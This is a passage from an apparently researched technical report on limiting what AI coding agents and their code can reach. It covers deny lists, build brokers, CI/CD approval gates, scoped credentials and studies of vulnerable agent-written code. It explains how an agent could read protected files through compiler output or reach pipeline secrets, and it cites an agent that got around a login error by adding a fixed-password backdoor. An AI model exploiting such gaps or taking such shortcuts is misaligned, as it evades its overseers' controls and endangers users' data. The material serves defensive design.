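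Roy puts more weight on the general findings than on the counts. Matching the text of a command doesn't control which files the command opens, and a permission that passes from a program to the programs it starts applies equally to the build and to whatever launched it. Measurements by Zheng and colleagues support the first finding. They had a coding agent produce 190 work sessions based on 38 rules from real software projects, and 114 of the sessions broke a rule. Three kinds of check that look only at the agent's tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations. They detected almost none when the forbidden action was inside another file that looked harmless to run. The researchers' own system, which works in the kernel, detected 77% overall. The experiment doesn't test Roy's case directly, since many of the rules concerned matters such as running tests before saving a change. But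 the tool-level checks failed for the same reason, which is that they couldn't detect what a program did after it started.

### The cost of a deny list

For five weeks, Roy maintained a deny list that protected the same two paths, a directory and a file. Over four revisions, the list grew from 14 rules to 488, 540, 556 and then 586. Each rule combines one command with one path, so the list has to repeat every command for each path.

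The revisions added 118, 13, 4 and then no new command names. The count fell because ordinary work had stopped turning up commands to add. The list could still be incomplete, and a deny list permits any command it leaves out. The last revision fixed an inconsistency in the existing rules. Fifteen commands were on the list for the directory but not for the single file, and nothing had checked that the two sets matched. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files, which prevents this particular mistake.

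The permission rules also blocked a fair amount of harmless work. Roy searched the session transcripts for refused commands and found 64 over seven weeks in June and July 2026. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands, and the harness refused the whole chain because just one contained something forbidden. Commonly, the agent tried to delete an old build and then configure and compile a new one. A rule against destructive commands blocked the deletion, so the compilation didn't run either.

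Roy attributes only four of the refusals to the protected files. Another 28 came from rules that confined the agent to certain places, 26 from the rule against destructive commands and five from deliberate tests, while one fitted no category. Four is a minimum, because the categories overlap and Roy assigned a refusal to the protected files only when no other category applied. The search also couldn't find refusals by the built-in file tools. Roy warns against using any of these counts to estimate a rate. A project whose protected files needed daily editing would produce a very different record.

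### File exclusion in other coding tools

Several coding tools let users list files that the agent should ignore. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes such a list for Docker's agents, whose file tools omit the listed files from directory listings and searches and block attempts to read or change them. But a command in the agent's shell can still open these files, and Docker warns that the list "is not a sandbox". Cursor's *Ignore files* similarly warns about terminal commands and outside tool servers.

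A list of this kind lets the compiler read a protected file only because the list doesn't apply to the shell, so any other program run there can read the file too. The list may still be enough to stop an agent from reading a file while it browses a project, which is probably how most unwanted reads begin.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a content exclusion feature. Roy quotes a note from GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* saying that neither Copilot's command-line version nor its agent mode in code editors supports it. The note is now out of date for the command-line version. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's app and command-line version now respect exclusions and won't use excluded files as context. The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors or programs that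 the agent starts.

Even where exclusion works, Copilot can receive some information about an excluded file indirectly. GitHub gives the example of a code editor that reads the file and passes on the types of the items defined in it. Much like Roy's compiler, the editor has a good reason to read the file, and its output reveals part of what it read.

### Deciding by purpose or by program

Security researchers call Roy's kind of rule purpose-based access control, in which a system permits or refuses access according to what the access is for. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which attach permitted purposes to data when it is collected and filter later queries against them. In an example from *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021), a clinic's system might release a health record for treating the patient but not for drug research.

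Roy draws on work by Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, who formalised the approach for relational databases and considered several ways for the system to determine the purpose. It could ask the requester, but then it has to trust the answer, just as an instruction file relies on trusting the agent. An administrator could instead register a program for one fixed purpose, but this fails if the program uses data for several purposes. Exempting the build from the deny list has the same weakness, because a compiler can print files as well as compile them. The system could also try to infer the purpose, which Byun and Li thought hard to do accurately.

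Byun and Li solved this by checking the stated purpose against something the requester doesn't control. Roy's setup has nothing suitable to check against, because the agent writes the entire command that the permission rules inspect. The kernel can observe possible proxies for purpose, such as which program opened a file and which program started that program, but it can't observe purpose itself.

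Type enforcement, which W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed in 1985, uses the identity of the program to decide access. An administrator assigns every running program to a domain and every file to a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. The system refuses anything not in the table, so forgetting an entry blocks access instead of permitting it, as it would with a deny list. An auditor can also check the whole policy by reading the table.

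Linux includes a version of type enforcement called SELinux, which can move a program into a new domain when the program starts. An administrator could give the model files a type that the compiler's domain may read and the agent's may not. Roy couldn't do this because it requires privileged control of the host's kernel. The method also takes work to maintain. Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX*, reported that this administrative work had kept the original form of type enforcement from wide use, and proposed a simpler version.

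Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane applies a related idea to coding agents. It attaches labels to programs and files and passes the labels on when one program starts another or reads a file. A rule can also depend on which program started the current one. Roy considers ActPlane the closest existing system. But the compiler inherits the agent's label when the agent starts it, so a rule that keeps the agent out of the model files also keeps the compiler out. The user can make an exception for the compiler, but then the agent can start the compiler and read what it prints. ActPlane also needs a privileged program to load its rules, so an ordinary user can't use it.

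*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent access to a file for one part of a task and then withdraws it. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse access after withdrawal, while a comparison system that never withdrew access allowed all ten. But PORTICO controls only the tool calls that pass through it, and it assumes a single reader. Roy's case has two readers: the agent, which should never have access to the model files, and the compiler, which needs access at every build.

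### A trusted build service

An ordinary user can get closer to the rule by running the build where the agent can't access it. Roy describes a trusted broker that does this. A second user account owns the protected files, which sit outside any folder the agent can open, and runs a build service. After editing the solver, the agent saves a revision of its code and asks the service to build it. The service fetches that revision, adds the model files, compiles everything and sends back a filtered reply.

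The agent can't edit the build recipe, the file that tells the compiler what to do, because it could add an instruction to print a file. Its request can specify only a revision, because if it could also add compiler options, it could choose a mode that prints source code.

The service resembles a credential broker, but its replies are harder to make safe because a build's output often contains part of the source code. Suppose the agent changes one of the solver's routines to take three inputs instead of two, and a protected model file still calls it with two. The build fails, and the compiler's error message includes the line from the protected file that makes the wrong call.

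If the service passes on the message, the agent can fix the error but has seen a protected line, and further failed builds may reveal others. Reporting only that the build failed would reveal almost nothing, but the agent would lose the feedback it needs to correct its work. The filter could instead report the kind of error and its location without the quoted text. That might be enough in this example, because the agent knows which routine it just changed. It would help less if the error depended on how the hidden model worked.

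Roy therefore calls the filter the actual security control. It also has to account for the possibility that the compiler's output leaks protected content, because the service compiles the agent's code under an account that can read the protected files. If the agent needs to run the solver, the service has to return the compiled program as well or run it for the agent, which raises the problem of output checking. A compiled program contains the models' constants and the names of routines, and may include file paths and line numbers for debugging. Removing the names and debugging information leaves mostly the constants. Groups that distribute proprietary models in compiled form commonly accept that much exposure, although someone may still be able to reconstruct the method.

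Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the service's recipe, and the agent must wait for that person whenever it adds a source file or a library that needs a new build step. Roy recommends the arrangement when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. If the protected files are still being developed, the arrangement removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

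### What a real enforcement point would need

Roy sets out four properties that a mechanism would need to enforce the rule. It would have to check access when a program opens a file, because the command that started the program may not mention the file. This requires a control beneath the agent's tools, such as one in the kernel.

Programs that the compiler starts must not inherit its permission to read the protected files either. Otherwise, one of them could act as a confused deputy and read a protected file for someone who isn't allowed to. The system therefore needs to track programs as they start others, which ActPlane's labels partly make possible.

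Starting the compiler must also not give the agent the compiler's permission to read the source files. Roy found no system with this property. The property is hard to provide because the agent has legitimate reasons to start the compiler many times a day, and the kernel detects the same program each time. The build service approximates it by letting the agent request a build but not decide how the compiler runs.

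Lastly, the mechanism would have to limit what the compiler returns to the agent. A rule about who may open a file can't determine how much of the file may appear in an error message. Roy found that none of the systems able to express the access rule prevents file contents from leaking this way, and doesn't offer a solution. CaMeL, which restricts what data may leave based on where it came from, addresses part of the problem but doesn't control the reading of files.

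Roy still uses the original arrangement, with a script that records every command the agent submits. The agent still sees the compiler's error messages and can obtain protected content through the compiler. Roy advises anyone with a similar setup to assume that protected content can leak through the build's output.

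## Where agent-written code gains access the agent lacks

A company that uses GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can keep secrets in one store for the agent and another for GitHub Actions, the service that tests, builds and releases code. GitHub says the agent can't read the Actions store, so companies can use it for any token Copilot shouldn't have. But Actions also runs the code that Copilot writes, on machines that can hold those same secrets.

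In GitHub Actions, a workflow file in the repository lists the jobs to run and the events that start them, such as a newly proposed change. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub gives the job a temporary token for acting on the repository, and the workflow can also pass stored secrets to the job. Any code in the job can use what the job passes to it, no matter who wrote the code.

Suppose the company with the nightly billing job keeps its repository on GitHub and asks Copilot to add a late fee to overdue invoices. With GitHub's default settings for the agent, and a release step that needs approval, the change goes through five stages:

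| Stage | Identity the code runs under | Secrets within its reach | Gate before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run in the agent's workspace | The agent's session | Those stored for the agent | None for each run |
| Checks on the proposed change | A workflow job | The job's token and any Actions secrets the workflow passes on | Someone with write access approves the run |
| Merge | None, because merging only changes the repository | None | Code review and the rules on the main branch |
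| Build and release | The release job | Keys for installing software in production | A reviewer approves the release |
| Production | The billing job's own account | The database password | The release approval |

The billing job as first described has no release stage. Each night it runs whatever is on the main branch, so code merged in the afternoon can use the database password by the next morning.

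### The agent's workspace

Copilot edits the billing code and tests it on a temporary machine. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says this workspace is firewalled and that the agent opens a draft pull request from it, a proposal to add its changes to the main code. The tests can use only the secrets stored for the agent. Copilot can't write to the main branch or merge its own pull request, so a mistake in the late-fee code can harm little beyond the workspace and any service whose key the agent holds.

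GitHub also checks the code automatically before Copilot finishes. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, the checks look for security flaws, libraries with published vulnerabilities and secrets left in the code, and Copilot tries to fix whatever they find. A repository administrator can turn the checks off. They don't limit what the code can reach when it later runs elsewhere.

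### Approval before the pipeline runs

Most companies run their own tests on every pull request. For the late fee, a workflow job might start the new billing code and connect it to a test database, using a password from the Actions store. This is the first point where the agent's code can use a secret the agent couldn't read.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that, by default, the company treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. No workflow runs on Copilot's changes until a person with write access to the repository approves it, because workflows may have tokens, secrets or permission to change the repository. GitHub asks that person to inspect the changes first, especially any edits to workflow files.

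The approver has to decide whether the code is safe to run, before any test results show whether it works. This is a narrower task than a full code review, but the approver still has to read the code.

Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to switch this approval off, which GitHub says is for speed. An agent improves its code by running tests and fixing whatever fails, and by default it needs a new approval each time it pushes a fix. Suppose Copilot takes six attempts to get the late-fee code to pass the tests, and someone takes 20 minutes to approve each run. The agent spends two hours waiting, and the approver is interrupted six times and may well read less carefully by the last one.

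With the approval off, the tests start immediately, and GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or access to the Actions secrets. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in its 0-to-5 scale of agent autonomy. At level 4, a person reviews only the finished result, such as a pull request, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. The levels describe how people use an agent, and one product can operate at several of them.

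How much protection a company loses by skipping the approval depends on what its workflows can access. If the tests on pull requests use a read-only token and no secrets, running the agent's code before approval gives it very little extra access, and two hours is a long time to wait to prevent that. If the same tests use a production key, the approval is the only human check before the agent's code can use that key. Removing the key from those tests is usually better than relying on someone to approve every run carefully.

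A large company may have hundreds of repositories, each with an administrator who can change the setting. GitHub advises the owners of such companies to tell administrators in advance which setting they prefer. In June, GitHub (2026) also released a public preview of a central control that lets owners list who may start workflows and which events may start them. Owners can allow or exclude Copilot, and GitHub checks the list before each run. By default, everyone who can write to a repository can also start its workflows, but the new rules separate these two rights.

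### OWASP's category for the risk

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, calls one risk at this stage "Poisoned Pipeline Execution". It is CICD-SEC-4 in OWASP's top ten risks for CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the industry's term for pipelines. Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023), an edition of the list by its founders, defines it as an attack in which someone who can change files in the source repository, but has no access to the build environment, manipulates the build by changing what the pipeline runs. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the attacker has no permission to touch the build environment but has authority over it.

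Agent-written code that runs in a build pipeline has the same access as the build job. It can read the job's secrets and files and connect to other machines on the same network. It can also pass altered software further down the pipeline, where it looks like a normal build. A carelessly written test has this access just as a deliberate attack does.

Attackers target pipelines for their credentials. GitHub describes a year of attacks in which malware spread to hundreds of open-source projects through weaknesses in package repositories and pipelines. The malware collected credentials to spread further and for later use.

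Palo Alto Networks recommends running unreviewed code only on isolated machines that hold no secrets. Where a pipeline does have secrets, every branch that can start it should have protection rules, and someone should review changes to the pipeline's definition before it runs. Each pipeline should receive only the credentials it needs, with the fewest privileges possible. The company also advises removing write access from people who don't use it and considering manual approval for runs that outsiders trigger. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives similar advice but first advises companies to avoid running unreviewed code in pipelines where possible.

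Some tests need a real service and can't run without secrets. The billing company could divide its tests into two groups. Tests that check the late-fee arithmetic on made-up customers need no password and can run on every pull request without approval. Tests that connect to a database can run once someone has read the change.

GitHub has made several of these protections automatic for changes from outsiders. The `pull_request_target` event runs a workflow with the repository's token and secrets even when an outsider proposed the change. In June, GitHub (2026) announced that its standard tool for fetching code would refuse to fetch an outsider's unreviewed code in the common cases where such a workflow would run it. It later announced that it would block these events by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs,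 but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes another measure, which holds runs that look suspicious until an owner approves them.

According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), many of GitHub's changes between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options. This matters because many administrators never change a default. Copilot's default is already the safer setting, and the option added in March removes the protection.

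### Who may edit the pipeline

Anyone who can edit a workflow file can decide which commands run and which secrets they receive. For this reason, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommend separation of duties in *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023). Developers who submit source code should not be able to change the build environment, and engineers who run builds should not be able to edit the source code.

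Giving a coding agent both roles would be easy, since it can write a workflow file as readily as any other. Jha and colleagues write that more autonomous agents edit pipelines and deploy software, among other things.

On GitHub, a company can name a team as the owner of particular files and require that team's approval for any change to them. GitHub recommends this for the files that configure Copilot, and the same rule can cover workflows. But the rule applies only when the change is merged, and a workflow can run on a pull request before then, using the edited version of its own file. A company that relies on separate ownership therefore also needs a control that applies before the run, such as required approval to run the workflow, which administrators can now switch off.

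The owners of the workflow file control which steps run and which secrets each step gets, but what a step does with those secrets also depends on any agent-written code it runs. The workflow might build the billing program and run its tests, for example, but the build scripts and tests are in other files, and the agent needs to edit at least the tests to do its work. The company should therefore give secrets only to steps that don't run the agent's code, where possible.

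### Merge and release

Copilot can't merge the late-fee code, so a person has to. NSA and CISA recommend a two-person rule, under which a developer can add code only after another developer has reviewed and approved it. The agencies wrote the rule for human authors. If the developer who gave Copilot the task is the only one who approves the result, only one person has looked at the code. Palo Alto Networks has a version that fits agents better, which says that no single entity, human or program, should be able to send sensitive code through the pipeline without outside verification.

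Once Copilot's change is merged into the main branch, it no longer gets special treatment. Workflows that start after the merge run the late-fee code like any other company code.

The release job builds the program and installs it in production, which requires some of the company's most powerful keys. GitHub lets companies put such keys in a protected environment. As GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains, a company can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and a job can't read the environment's secrets until one of them approves. The company can also stop people from approving releases they started, and can limit the environment to certain branches.

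A branch limit works only if GitHub checks the right branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes a correction to this check. GitHub now applies the limit to the version of the code that the job runs, instead of the branch that the proposed change came from. This is meant to keep jobs started by pull requests from getting the environment's secrets by accident.

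Administrators can bypass the gate unless the company forbids this. On a company's own runners, GitHub doesn't isolate the job in a container, so the environment's secrets need as much protection as any others. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, and a billing system is unlikely to be public. A small company on the Pro or Team plan would have to rely on branch limits and its review before the merge. On the Free plan, a private repository can't have protected environments, so the company would have only the review.

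After a reviewer approves, the job receives its secrets, and everything the job runs can try to use them. That may include build scripts and the installation scripts of outside libraries, and the agent may have chosen some of those libraries. Palo Alto Networks recommends running installation scripts separately, without access to secrets. The billing company could go further and build the program in a job that holds no keys. A second job would then use the keys to copy the finished program to the production server, without running any of the agent's code.

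### Credentials that last for one job

NSA and CISA advise companies to avoid long-term credentials between programs wherever possible and to use the temporary ones that cloud providers offer. On GitHub, a job can get one through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service confirm an identity to another. The job requests a signed statement from GitHub with details such as its repository, branch, workflow and environment. It sends the statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the details with a rule the company has set. If they match, the provider issues a short-lived access token.

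The company then has no permanent cloud key to store in Actions, and a stolen token is of little use by the next day. In GitGuardian's retest, most of the leaked credentials still worked after four years, which shows how much an expiry time can help. But an expiry time doesn't limit what a program does while the job is running, and a hostile build script can do a lot of harm with ten minutes of access to the production server.

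The company's rule must also be narrow. If it accepts any job from the billing repository, a test of unreviewed code can get the same token as a release. Requiring the release environment as well excludes the test, because a job can enter that environment only after approval. Railway's attackers benefited from a similar mistake, when an internal system accepted a credential meant only for builds.

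Many services still need an ordinary stored secret. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledges that these secrets are hard to use safely because it ties them to a whole repository or organisation. It plans to let companies tie each secret to particular branches, environments or workflows, so that a modified workflow won't receive it. It also plans to stop letting everyone who can write code to a repository manage its secrets.

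According to the same roadmap, GitHub's own runners allow unrestricted outbound network access. The tests for the late-fee code have few secrets and run behind a firewall in Copilot's workspace, but on a standard GitHub runner they may have more secrets and no firewall.

GitHub plans to address this with a firewall that blocks jobs from contacting any address not on an allowlist. The firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so a program that took complete control of the machine still couldn't change the rules. Companies could record where their jobs connect and write the allowlist from that record. In March, GitHub expected a public preview within six to nine months.

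An allowlist is stricter than the filter NSA and CISA suggest, which blocks only addresses already known to be malicious and so can't stop a program from sending data to a new one. But a program may still be able to send data to an address on the allowlist, as with a credential broker's list of domains.

### What build provenance proves

Even careful review protects production only if the program running there was built from the code the reviewer read. Build provenance is a signed record that links the program to its source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for such records. A record identifies the program by a digest, a short value computed from the program's contents that changes if the program changes. It also lists the build service and, usually, the exact source code revision.

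SLSA grades builds by how hard the build record is to forge. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users define. When an agent can edit the build scripts, protecting the key matters most, because those scripts run during the build and could otherwise sign a false record.

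The billing company could have its production server check the record before installing anything. The server would refuse a program that someone had built on a laptop, built from a different repository or altered after the build. This would stop an intruder who got into the company's file storage and swapped the billing program for another.

It wouldn't stop a harmful line that entered the repository in the normal way. If the late-fee code copies customers' addresses into a log, the build service will still compile it and sign an accurate record. The record doesn't show, at any of these levels, that the code is safe or that anyone reviewed it. SLSA has a separate track for how changes enter a repository. Its highest level requires review by two people, but that establishes only that a review took place.

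A related document, the software bill of materials, lists the outside components in a program. NSA and CISA warn that attackers can manipulate these lists and other files in the pipeline, so a company can't assume they are accurate. Provenance from a level 3 build is harder to falsify, but an investigator who finds the address-copying line can use that provenance mainly to learn which revision and build put the line into production.

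### The billing job's reach in numbers

In production, the late-fee code runs under the billing job's account. The earlier gates no longer limit it, and its access depends on the database credential the company gives it.

Suppose the company has 20,000 customers and keeps 30 values on each, including name, address, bank details and every service used. The simplest credential lets the job read and change all 600,000 values.

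The company could instead create a view, which is a stored query that programs can read as if it were a table. This one has a row for each customer, with an account number, the total charge for the month and whether the last invoice is overdue. The job's new credential can read only the view. The agent's code adds the late fee and passes the amounts to a mailing program, which the agent can't edit. The mailing program looks up the names and addresses and sends the invoices.

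| What a faulty or hostile program could reach (invented figures) | Credential for every customer record | Credential for the view of monthly totals |
|---|---|---|
| Values it can read | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Names, addresses and bank details | All 20,000 customers' | None |
| Values it can change in the database | 600,000 | None |
| Invoices it can get wrong | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A faulty program with the full credential might write whole customer records to a log or overwrite them with blanks. A hostile one could copy the bank details or replace them with someone else's. With the view, the worst leak is a list of account numbers and the amount owed on each. Anyone who has another list matching account numbers to names could work out who owes what, but nobody could use the leaked list to take money from a customer's bank account.

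The last row is the same for both credentials because the job has to set the contents of each invoice. If the late-fee code charges all 20,000 customers £400 instead of £40, the company overcharges them by £7.2 million in total. The mailing program could reduce the overcharge by comparing each invoice with the view and rejecting any that exceeds the monthly total by more than the late fee. With a fee of £15, the largest possible overcharge falls to £300,000.

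Staged release further reduces the possible loss from a bug. The company uses the new version for a small share of customers and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. NSA and CISA mention gradual release as a way to limit a bug's impact. If the first stage covers 1% of customers, or 200 people, an error of £360 per customer would cost them £72,000 in total without the mailing program's check and at most £3,000 with it.

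A staged release depends on someone noticing the problem, so it works better against wrong charges than against leaks. It limits what the new version can read only if the company also narrows the credential. A version that bills 200 people can still copy the records of the other 19,800 on its first night if it has the password to all the records.

The view also needs an owner. Developers often keep the definitions of a database's tables and views in the same repository as the program that uses them, and the release job applies any changes with an administrator's credential. An agent that can edit those definitions could add the bank details to the view, and the billing job could then read them with its existing narrow credential.

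## Accidental flaws and deliberate backdoors

How much a company needs gates and narrow credentials depends on what an agent's code is likely to contain. Most of the harmful code researchers have found in agents' work appears to be accidental. Jha and colleagues explain that models can write insecure code even without an attacker, because they aim for code that runs and does what the user literally asked, and users usually don't state their security requirements. Someone who asks Copilot to write code for a late fee is unlikely to add that customers mustn't see each other's invoices.

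A backdoor is code that someone adds on purpose to create hidden access or behaviour. The few well-documented cases were written by people. Backdoors are probably much rarer than mistakes, but nobody knows how rare, because successful ones stay hidden.

### How often agents write vulnerable code

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something it shouldn't, such as reveal another user's data. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for vulnerabilities in finished software. "Vibe coding" means building a program by describing it to an AI, often without reading much of the code. They collected 9,041 open-source projects made with Claude Code or with Lovable, a service that builds whole applications from a conversation. AI had written at least 90% of each project. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone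 could visit, and the researchers audited 200 at random.

The researchers confirmed at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%. They found an average of about six per application and rated almost two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical. The most common kind was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. In a typical case, the application has permission to read the whole database but doesn't check which records a visitor is entitled to see. A visitor who lacks that permission can then get the data through the application, much as Bob got the password file through Alice.

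Deng and colleagues also examined each project's history to find out how the flaws arose. They attributed 752 of the 1,186 flaws to missing knowledge, meaning that the agent or the user hadn't recognised a security requirement. Another 274 came from putting a working result first. For example, one agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in with a fixed password. The remaining 160 came from tasks that the agent lost track of. One live application let people log in without checking their passwords, and its code still contained a reminder to add the check later.

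The researchers didn't audit any human-written applications, so the 91% figure isn't evidence that agents write worse code than people. The figure also applies to whole applications, typically about 8,000 lines long. The confirmed flaws average roughly one per 2,400 lines, so if they were spread evenly, a small change like the late fee would usually add none. Speed may also have contributed to the flaws, since half of the projects in the collection went from first commit to last in little more than a week, which left little time to check the code.

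Newer models still write vulnerable code, and how often they do so depends on the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In each of the first experiment's 96 tasks, an agent running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM 5.3 had to write a new web application in a repository that sometimes contained other applications. The new application didn't depend on the others, but insecure ones still lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with having no other applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

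The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In these languages a program can easily read or write memory outside the area meant for it, which attackers can sometimes exploit. The researchers found 20 places where a developer had once made this mistake, removed the code there and asked each agent to write it again from a short description. In one version of the project, similar code elsewhere contained the safety check that the new code needed, and in the other version that similar code lacked the check.

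GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that passed the security test in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it wasn't. The average gap across the five models was 35.4 points, and the smallest was 25. These percentages don't measure how often agents write insecure code in everyday work, because Sun and colleagues chose places where a serious mistake was possible and where the agent had something similar to copy. But the gap is strong evidence that agents copy flaws from existing code. If the billing company's older code builds its database queries unsafely, the late-fee code may well do the same.

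Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap. Warning them not to copy bugs, or asking them to follow good security practice, only partly closed it. Ignorance wasn't the whole problem, because the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time when the researchers asked them to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere 76.5% of the time. A model's explanation of its own work is weak evidence by itself, but these explanations agree with the experiment.

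Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, examined first drafts of much shorter programs. Four Claude models each wrote Python code for 26 tasks built around nine common kinds of weakness, repeating every task 20 times. Surikov then checked the drafts with two scanners that search code for patterns associated with known flaws. The scanners found nothing in 54% of the drafts by Opus 4.8, the best of the four models, and in 31% of those by Haiku 4.5, the smallest. As in Sun and colleagues' second experiment, the tasks gave the models many chances to make mistakes, so the scanners would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary programs.

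### What a scanner finding proves

A finding shows that code matches one of the scanner's rules. Someone still has to find out whether an attacker could reach that code and whether doing so would cause harm.

The process that Deng and colleagues used shows how much a count can shrink when someone checks it. They ran four automated audits of each application, using AI agents that could also call on ordinary scanning tools, and then reduced the results in stages:

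| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Four automated audits of each application | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI had introduced | 2,125 |
| After an AI agent traced each flaw and tried a harmless test on the live site | 1,287 |
| After two researchers independently judged the flaw exploitable | 1,186 |

The first drop came mostly from removing duplicates, since several audits often reported the same flaw. The later stages removed 44% of the 2,125 distinct candidates. Without those stages, the study would have reported nearly eleven flaws per application instead of six.

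Counts can also depend on a few unusual cases. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, scanned 675 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub for security-related work, mostly in 2025. They compared each project before and after the change to count only new findings, and the scanner reported 853. But 289 of these were the same warning, about search patterns that can run very slowly on certain inputs, in Copilot pull requests that the projects had rejected. One pull request had 109 findings.

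The share of pull requests with any new finding, 15.4% (104 of the 675), is therefore more informative. The projects merged 51 of those 104. Even this rate depends on how researchers define security-related work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched the same collection of about 33,000 pull requests and found 1,293 security-related ones, nearly twice as many. Much of that work was tests, documentation and configuration, where a new vulnerability is less likely than in a login routine.

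Some confirmed findings are minor, and a few result from how the experiment was set up. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) confirmed 75 findings in AI-built web applications and rated 46 of them low severity. Most of the 75 concerned configuration. The researchers had put every application in the same kind of container, which ran programs with full administrator rights, and the scan counted this as a flaw each time. A developer could fix it by changing the container, regardless of what code the model wrote.

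A scan that finds nothing proves even less. Jha and colleagues note that such scanners can detect only known patterns. Whether one customer may read another's invoice depends on the company's own rules, which a general scanner doesn't have.

The same limitation affects attempts to repair code automatically. Surikov had the models fix their own drafts, first using another model's review and then using the scanners' findings as well. Findings fell by 42% with the review alone and by 57% with both. But Surikov measured the results with the same two scanners, so part of the extra improvement may only show that a model can remove the specific findings it is given. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new kind of finding.

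Running a known attack against the finished program gives stronger evidence. A successful attack shows that the flaw is real, but a program that withstands one attack may still be open to another. Sun and colleagues tested each piece of C or C++ code against one known flaw, so their results are an upper limit on how much of the code was secure.

### Two applications that exposed their users' data

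*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a weakness Palmer discovered, which affected many applications made with Lovable. These applications often keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A visitor's browser sends requests directly to the database, which uses row-level security rules to decide which records that visitor may read or change. On 20 March 2025, Palmer found that one such site, Linkable, had no effective rules for its table of users, so anyone could retrieve the whole table, including about 500 email addresses.

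Palmer and a colleague then checked the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10.3%), they found data that the database's rules didn't adequately protect. The data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services. The check didn't cover pages behind a login, so the real share may have been higher. But an automated check can't always tell whether a developer meant data to be public.

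In April, Lovable introduced a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked whether a project had any row-level rules but not whether they were correct. In May, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable's database and mark it as paid without paying.

Palmer worked for Replit, which also sells an AI tool for building applications, and so had a commercial interest in the story. Lovable disputes the vulnerability on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. That argument is about who should have written the rules, and it does little to help the people whose details were in the tables or the customers who chose Lovable because they couldn't write such rules themselves.

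A similar mistake affected Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. Its founder had publicly credited AI with building it, saying "I didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers looked at the site on 31 January and found within minutes that they could read and change its entire database without logging in. The database held 1.5 million tokens that gave control of agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained users' OpenAI keys.

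Wiz traced the exposure to a single Supabase setting. Moltbook's team closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz reported the first one. The repair took several rounds because the researchers kept finding more open tables, and because the first fixes stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but not from editing posts. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same problem.

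Hiding credentials from the AI wouldn't have prevented either exposure. In both cases, the browser used a Supabase key that is safe to publish as long as the database has proper rules. Hiding the data wouldn't have helped much either, because most users supplied theirs, including their email addresses, after the AI had written the application. Both applications lacked a limit in the database itself, like the view that the billing company used to keep bank details away from its nightly job.

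### Three backdoors with human authors

A check that catches 90% of flaws should remove about that share of accidental ones, but it may remove no backdoors if their author knows about the check and chooses flaws it misses. For the same reason, a study of accidental vulnerabilities can't show how common backdoors are, so researchers have to rely on the few that have been discovered.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an early backdoor in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. He had changed a compiler so that it added a hidden password of his choosing whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also passed this behaviour on to new versions of itself. The source code of both the compiler and the login program could then look normal.

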